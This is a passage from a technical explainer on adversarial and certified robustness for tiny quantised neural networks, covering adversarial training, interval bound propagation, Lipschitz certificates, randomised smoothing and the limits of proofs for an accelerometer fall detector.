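| Ternary network | 94.8% | 94.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% | 95.4% |

Four very different attacks left the standard network with almost the same accuracy. This would be unlikely if the test worked correctly, but a fault, such as altered recordings on the wrong scale for that network, could cause it. The ternary network was slightly more accurate under the Boundary Attack than without it on all three datasets. A working attack causes wrong labels, so this one probably failed on nearly every input.

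For images, the two gradient attacks were also very small. Their L1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes, was 0.6. That is about 0.15 of a brightness level per pixel when spread over the 1,024 pixels of a greyscale CIFAR-10 image. The CIFAR-10 attacks in the main comparison used 100 images, so chance could shift the results by about four percentage points.

### How small can a robust network be?

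A network may need more units to keep every training example at a distance from the border than to label the examples correctly, because the border may need more bends. This could be a problem on a chip with little memory. Mousavi, Zoljodi and Daneshtalab measured the effect in six sizes of MobileNet-tiny, a small image network, in *Analysing robustness of tiny deep neural networks*.

They trained the networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that aims for both a low loss on the original image and similar scores for the original and altered images. The budget was 8/255, or eight brightness levels. They then attacked each network with 20 steps of projected gradient descent and the same budget. The table shows five of the six networks. The last column is adversarial accuracy divided by clean accuracy, or roughly the share of correct labels that stayed correct under attack.

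| Weights and other parameters | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Correct labels that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 million | 69.2% | 39.9% | 58% |
| 0.52 million | 76.0% | 46.8% | 62% |
| 0.82 million | 75.5% | 46.3% | 61% |
| 1.09 million | 78.2% | 48.0% | 61% |
| 2.28 million | 79.2% | 47.1% | 60% |

Most of the improvement came from the first 30% increase in size. Making the network more than four times larger after that brought almost no further gain. The last column barely changes, so the larger networks mostly did better under attack because they labelled more images correctly before the attack. The differences among the four larger networks are small enough that another training run might put them in a different order.

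The researchers also measured instability, which is how much an attack changed the network's scores, whether or not the label changed. It nearly doubled from the smallest network to the largest, from 3.75 to 7.27. Low instability alone is not a good reason to choose a small network, because a network that gave every class the same score would have an instability of zero and be useless. The smallest network's scores may have changed less partly because its predictions were less confident.

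The 73.2% that Costa and Pinto measured on CIFAR-10 is consistent with these results because their AutoAttack budget was about one brightness level, an eighth of the budget here. In the experiment by Huckelberry and colleagues, an undefended int8 network kept a similar 38.0% with the full eight levels, but the attackers had only a rough copy of the network, while Mousavi and colleagues attacked each network using its own gradients.

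At one byte per parameter, the smallest network would take about 400 KB and the second about 520 KB. Both would fit on a board with 1 MB of storage but not on a $2 chip with 128 KB. Mousavi and colleagues report no quantised versions or on-device tests, so it is unknown how much robustness remains below 400 KB.

The shape of a network may matter as well as its size. Mousavi and colleagues cite research on much larger networks, where adding parameters didn't always improve robustness and shrinking the last layers could help. In their own tests, two networks with 1.09 million parameters each, widened in different ways, scored within 0.2 points of each other under attack.

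### Random noise

Adding random noise to the training windows takes much less computation than running an attack on each one. It helps the network handle ordinary sensor noise, but protects it far less against a perturbation calculated to cause an error.

The linear detector shows the difference. Suppose training uses the squared error, (s − t)², where s is the score and t is the wanted score. Independent noise with a standard deviation of σ on each reading changes the average error to

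(s − t)² + σ² × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w₃₀₀²)

This is Jacobian regularisation again, because the weights are the detector's slopes. If a score misses its target by 0.2, noise with σ = 0.1 g raises the average squared error from 0.04 to 0.0403. An attacker who can change each reading by 0.1 g can move the score another 0.3 away from the target, which raises the squared error to 0.5², or 0.25. Noise of the same size as the attack therefore adds too little error for training to change the weights much.

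Real networks benefit somewhat more than this suggests. In Carlini and Wagner's 2017 test, described earlier, noise training raised the average change needed for an attack by about 30% on handwritten digits and 18% on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training made DeepFool's changes on CIFAR-10 about five times as large. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks were different.

### Simulated faults and false readings

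An engineer can prepare the network for readings outside the operating envelope by adding simulated faults to the training recordings. For the fall detector, these could include rotating the readings to imitate a badly fitted clip, freezing one axis, cutting off peaks at 4 g, shifting the zero point by 0.04 g, or adding the rattle of a loose clip. Each altered window keeps its original label, so the network learns to recognise a fall despite the fault.

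This works only if the window still contains enough information to determine the right label. If all three axes freeze, nothing in the window distinguishes a fall from standing still. Keeping the label "falling" would teach the network to raise the alarm whenever the sensor freezes, so these windows need a separate "fault" label or a stuck-value check. The training also covers only the faults that the engineer thought of. None of the studies above trained on simulated sensor faults, so an engineer would have to measure the benefit on recordings from real faulty devices.

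Training helps least against false readings within the envelope. The engineer might add a false 2 Hz wave to recordings of people standing still and keep the label "still". If the wave imitates walking well, the training data will contain nearly identical windows labelled "still" and "walking", and no set of weights can classify both correctly. The network needs an input that differs between the two cases, such as readings from a second accelerometer with a different resonant frequency.

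Adversarial training has a similar limit with motion sensors. A budget of 0.1 g may be enough against an attacker who can alter the digital readings only slightly, but sound moved some accelerometers' readings by more than 1 g. Training with a 1 g budget would make the detector ignore most of the difference between walking and standing still. A designer could instead restrict the training attack to changes that sound can produce, such as a wave with a chosen frequency, size and starting point. The detector could then use more of the real signal, although this would not help when the false wave looks exactly like real movement.

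## Can robustness be proved for a range of inputs?

Adversarial training protects a network against the attacks that someone has tried, but a better attack may still succeed. For a small network, an engineer can sometimes prove that no perturbation within a stated limit can change the label. Existing proofs for int8 networks cover changes of a few integer steps per input, far less than a loudspeaker can add to some accelerometers' readings.

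### What a certificate covers

For one input x and one budget ε, a certificate proves that every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε gets the same label as x. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) contrasts this formal guarantee with testing, which shows only how a network performed against particular attacks.

A certificate for 0.05 g doesn't cover a change of 0.06 g, and it doesn't mean that the label is right. If the fall detector labels a fall "walking", a certificate for that window proves that the label will still be "walking" after any change of up to 0.05 g. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network labels correctly and that also have a certificate.

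Suppose the fall detector has 61% accuracy under an attack and 48% certified accuracy with the same budget. Its accuracy against the strongest possible attack is then between 48% and 61%, and a better proof could raise the lower bound.

Some papers leave misclassified inputs out when they calculate the share of inputs with a robustness proof. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025), which tests a time-series anomaly detector for a space application, divides the number of proofs by the number of correctly labelled series. If a network labels 900 of 1,000 series correctly and 720 of those have a proof, this rate is 80%, but the certified accuracy, which counts all 1,000 series, is 72%.

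### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation starts with a range for each input and works out a range for every unit, one layer at a time. Take a unit that calculates ReLU(2a − b), with a between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between 0.4 and 0.6. The smallest result combines the smallest a with the largest b, and the largest result does the opposite:

2 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2
2 × 1.1 − 0.4 = 1.8

Both are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them and the output lies in [1.2, 1.8]. If this is the score for "falling", and the same method shows that no other class can score above 1.0, then "falling" has the highest score for every a and b in their ranges.

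For a whole layer, it is easier to track the middle of each range and its half-width. The middle goes through the layer as an ordinary input would. The new half-width is the sum of the old half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) writes this as |W|·ε for the first layer. Here the middle is 2 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the half-width is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3.

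The ranges get wider than they should because the method doesn't track how the units are related. Suppose a second unit calculates 2a, which lies in [1.8, 2.2], and the next layer subtracts it from the first unit. The true result is (2a − b) − 2a = −b, which lies in [−0.6, −0.4]. But the method calculates the ends as 1.2 − 2.2 = −1.0 and 1.8 − 1.8 = 0, which makes the range five times as wide as the true one. The lower end would require a to be 0.9 and 1.1 at the same time.

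More layers make this worse. If every unit has 16 inputs with weights of 0.5 or −0.5, each layer multiplies the half-width by 8, so 0.1 becomes 0.8, then 6.4, then 51. The ranges for the four classes soon overlap, and the method can't prove that the network is robust, even if it is.

One remedy is to track how the values depend on each other. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) does this with zonotopes, which represent each value as a constant plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. With a = 1 + 0.1e₁ and b = 0.5 + 0.1e₂, the first unit is 1.5 + 0.2e₁ − 0.1e₂ and the second is 2 + 0.2e₁. Subtracting the second from the first cancels e₁ and leaves −0.5 − 0.1e₂, whose range is exactly [−0.6, −0.4]. Zonotopes still become too wide when a ReLU unit could be either on or off, because the method must then approximate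 the bend in the function and add a new unknown for the error.

The other remedy is to train the network so that simple intervals are good enough. For each training example, the program calculates the loss from the lowest possible score for the right class and the highest possible scores for the others. Weights that widen the ranges raise the loss, so training reduces them. The budget starts at zero and grows slowly during training. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that such training can make the bounds tight, although they can be quite loose for networks in general. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) reports that the method fails to certify networks trained in the ordinary way, so an engineer has to choose it before training the network.

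### The Lipschitz argument

A quicker proof needs only two numbers. Let m be the gap between the winning class's score and its nearest rival's before the softmax, and suppose that no such gap can change by more than L for each unit of change in the input. The label can't change until the gap reaches zero, so it is safe for any change smaller than

m / L

Both *When Certificates Fail* (2026) and later work on certified defences credit Hein and Andriushchenko with an early guarantee of this type.

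The simple linear detector from earlier has a single score s, so m is the distance from s to zero. Under the L∞ norm, L is the sum of the absolute values of its 300 weights, or 3 per g. A window that scores 0.2 therefore keeps its label if each reading changes by less than 0.2/3, or about 0.067 g. This is consistent with the earlier attack, which changed the label of such a window with 0.1 g.

In a network with several layers, the simplest way to get L is to multiply together each layer's largest growth factor. The result is usually much too high, because a single change is unlikely to grow as much as possible in every layer, so the true safe distance may be many times larger than m/L.

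The argument suits small devices because the engineer can calculate L in advance, leaving the device only a subtraction and a comparison for each rival class. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier for fully connected ReLU networks and proves that it is correct. The certifier was inspired by a training method for networks that are robust everywhere. Its developers found faults in the design and code of earlier certifiers that undermined their guarantees.

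### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. The program adds random noise to many copies of the input, labels each copy and picks the most frequent label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and at least a share p of all noisy copies gets the winning label, no change with an L2 norm below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.1 g and p = 0.9, R is 0.1 × 1.28, or about 0.13 g. Spread over 300 readings, that is about 0.007 g each, or a quarter of an integer step.

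*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved this guarantee and achieved 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes with an L2 norm below 0.5. It reports that no other certified defence had been shown to work at that scale.

The program can't know p exactly, so it labels a large sample and uses a cautious estimate. This usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 predictions per input, according to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026). At 0.96 ms per prediction, 100,000 predictions take 96 seconds, but the fall detector fills a new window every two seconds. The spoken-word network that Lamaakal and colleagues measured needs 170 ms per prediction and would take almost five hours to make 100,000.

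The engineer can't avoid this by doing the work in advance on a computer. The guarantee applies to the majority label, so a device that runs the network once per window isn't using the classifier the proof covers.

*Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (2024) argues that using far fewer copies reduces the radius R only slightly. If 90% of the copies agree, going from 100,000 copies to 1,000 reduces R from about 0.13 g to 0.11 g at 99.9% confidence. At 0.96 ms each, 1,000 predictions take about a second, which would be just about practical, although the battery would have to power a thousand times as many predictions.

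Lin and colleagues avoid the repeated predictions by running the network only once. Their method estimates how noise would spread through the network, treating the network as linear near that input, and draws samples from a simple distribution over the class scores. They report speedups of up to 494 times on a Raspberry Pi 4 and a Jetson Orin Nano, both much larger than a microcontroller. They give a theoretical justification, but the samples come from the approximate distribution, so the confidence level doesn't account for errors in the approximation. The method also needs the network's slopes at each input, which a typical microcontroller program doesn't calculate.

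Smoothing usually lowers accuracy as well, because the network has to classify noisy inputs. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) tested it on a dataset of chlorine concentrations. When σ rose from 0.1 to 0.4, one network's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 59.5%, while its average certified radius rose only from 0.144 to 0.243.

Some probabilistic certificates sound similar but guarantee much less. *ProCerDCL* (2026) certifies simulated int8 networks against randomly sampled changes, not every change in the range. Its certified radius grew 3.8 to 6.5 times as fast as the budget of an attack in a single chosen direction. Random noise is much less harmful than a calculated perturbation of the same size, so such a radius is useful against sensor noise but not against attackers.

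### A proof for the float network may not hold after quantisation

The methods above usually assume exact arithmetic. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) showed that rounding can invalidate a finding that a network is robust, or a finding that it is vulnerable. In the paper's example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one binary digit after the point, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three. If a rival class scores 0.3, it wins with two digits but loses with one or three, so adding a digit can make an input vulnerable.

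The test used an 890-unit network that reads handwritten digits. The budget was one brightness level for most of the images and two for the rest. The table covers the 244 images for which every calculation finished. The last column is for the unquantised network.

| | 6 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits | 10 bits | Unquantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 73.4% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 94.3% | 95.5% | 94.7% |
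| Accuracy against every change in the budget | 69.7% | 86.5% | 88.9% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Proof for the unquantised network was wrong for this one | 25.0% | 6.6% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | – |

Overall robustness across the images never fell as the number of bits rose, but some individual images were robust at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9 and 10. This matters because a certificate applies to a single input.

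The 25% in the bottom row, or 61 images, probably exaggerates the effect of rounding on robustness. The 6-bit network mislabelled about 65 images without any attack, and only about 9 more could be attacked successfully, so most of the 61 were probably ordinary mistakes. At 8 bits, the 2.9% is only seven images, but that is still enough to make a proof for the float network unreliable for the product.

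### Exact verification

With a budget of one integer step, each of the fall detector's 300 inputs can take three values, which gives 3³⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, possible windows, too many to test. Giacobbe and colleagues instead described every multiplication, rounding and clipping in the network as a logical formula over bits. They then used a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula, to look for an input within the budget that gets a different label. The solver either finds one or proves that none exists.

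At 8 bits, the median time was 3 hours 41 minutes per image, and it roughly doubled with every additional bit. With a larger network of 2,238 units, every attempt at 7 bits or more ran out of time after 16 hours.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, simplified the formulas, mainly by working out in advance which units could never reach their limits. On a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters, the median time for digit images dropped from 2,798 seconds to 5, excluding images on which the solver ran out of time. The solver reached an answer for every image with a budget of one step, but for only 55.7% with a budget of four. A network of this size would fit on the $2 chip with 128 KB of storage, so exact verification is possible for some real products if the budget is small.

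The same paper proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, which suggests it may be fundamentally harder than verifying unquantised ones. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) argue in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that many people have misread this result. The proof allows a richer language for stating the property, and it uses numbers whose width in bits grows exponentially with the size of the problem. For a fixed precision, such as 8 bits, they show that the problem is NP-complete, as it is for unquantised networks. A proposed adversarial example is then quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Quantisation does, however, make some of the fastest solvers for ordinary ReLU networks unusable.

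### Training int8 networks for a proof

*Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2022) combined interval training with eight-bit arithmetic. Rounding and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers, so the program can apply them to both ends of a range and still get a valid range.

Their verifier first tries the intervals. If these don't prove that the label is safe, it runs projected gradient descent to look for an adversarial example. If that fails too, it splits the range of one input in half and repeats the process on each half. Because the inputs are integers, splitting must eventually give an answer, but the researchers stopped it after 20 seconds per image. With a budget of four steps, splitting only reduced the share of undecided digits from 3.51% to 3.47%, so almost all the benefit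 came from the training.

The table gives clean and certified accuracy, with budgets in integer steps. For CIFAR-10, the researchers varied a penalty that keeps the weights small.

| Task | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1 step | Certified, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Pictures of clothing | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-10, strong penalty | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
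| CIFAR-10, medium penalty | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10, weak penalty | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

The results are excellent for digits, which are an easy task. On CIFAR-10, the network could be accurate or certifiable, but not both. Lechner and colleagues traced this to clipping during training. The wide ranges reach the ends of the eight-bit scale, where the gradient is zero, so the weights stop improving.

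Costa and Pinto's adversarially trained int8 network kept 73.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a transferred attack of about one brightness level. That is more than twice the best certified accuracy for a one-level change, but no proof guarantees it.

The networks are also large for a microcontroller, and none of these experiments ran on one. The convolutional layers of the digit network alone contain about 3 million parameters, or 3 MB at one byte each, which is more than any of the three boards listed at the start can store. The clothing network needs roughly 0.4 to 1 MB, depending on how its layers treat the edges of the image.

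### Proofs for sensor data

A certificate for a test window doesn't cover the windows that the device records later, but the device can compute a certificate for each new window. With intervals, this takes about twice as many multiplications as an ordinary prediction, one set for the middles and one for the half-widths. It works even if an attacker has already altered the window, because a certificate for 0.05 g means that the genuine window has the same label if it is within 0.05 g of the received one. The program should treat a window without a certificate as a possible fall, like any other rejected window.

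Athavale and colleagues aim for a proof that covers all inputs at once. Any network that assigns more than one label has a border between labels, so some neighbouring inputs must get different ones. They therefore require only that two inputs get the same label if the difference between them is within the budget and the network's scores for both are high. Combined with a score threshold, this ensures that no small change can turn an accepted "falling" into an accepted "walking". An attacker could still push the score below the threshold.

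Their tool handles networks with up to 500 ReLU units in one layer, compared with 15 for the previous method. They tested it on a network that recognises activities from wearable sensors and is close to the fall detector in size and purpose. However, the analysis uses real numbers instead of int8 arithmetic. The benchmarks have up to 561 inputs. In the standard activity dataset with 561 inputs, the inputs are summary features, such as averages, so a budget for them doesn't translate directly into g.

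*When Certificates Fail* tests embedded models that interpret signals from the nervous system, and reports that a model can pass certification and still fail its task. The certificates prove a limit on how far the model's outputs can move. If a proof shows that no score changes by more than 0.5, but "falling" leads the next class by only 0.2, the proof is correct and the label can still change. An engineer therefore has to compare the limit with the gap between the class scores.

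### Do the budgets match a physical attacker?

For the fall detector, one integer step is about 0.03 g. A budget of four steps (0.125 g) would cover the 0.04 g shift from a cold day, ordinary sensor noise and small differences between chips. It would not cover the sound attacks that moved some accelerometers by more than 1 g (32 steps), or the complete failure of a sensor channel, which *When Certificates Fail* names as a realistic disturbance.

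The usual budgets also allow changes that a loudspeaker can't make. An L∞ budget, for example, lets the attacker change all 300 readings independently. Suppose clipping in the amplifier adds the same unknown offset, between −0.5 and 0.5 g, to all 100 readings on one axis. For the linear detector, interval bounds treat these readings as independent, so they allow the score to change by up to 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. But if the signs of the 100 weights are random, the weights typically add up to about 0.1 or −0.1, so a shared offset changes the score by at most about 0.05.

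A zonotope can represent this attack exactly, with a single unknown for all 100 readings. If no reading is clipped, the engineer could certify a window that scores 0.2 against offsets of up to about 2 g, compared with 0.2 g if each reading could change independently. A sound wave has more settings, since its frequency and starting point can vary too, but still far fewer than 300. Randomised smoothing is similarly limited. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary Gaussian noise can certify only a round L2 region, and describes work on noise that certifies other shapes. None of the studies above certified a network against a model of sound or radio interference.

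Even a well-matched budget can't protect against a false signal that looks exactly like real movement. If a certificate guaranteed the label "still" despite a false wave identical to walking, the network would also label real walking "still".
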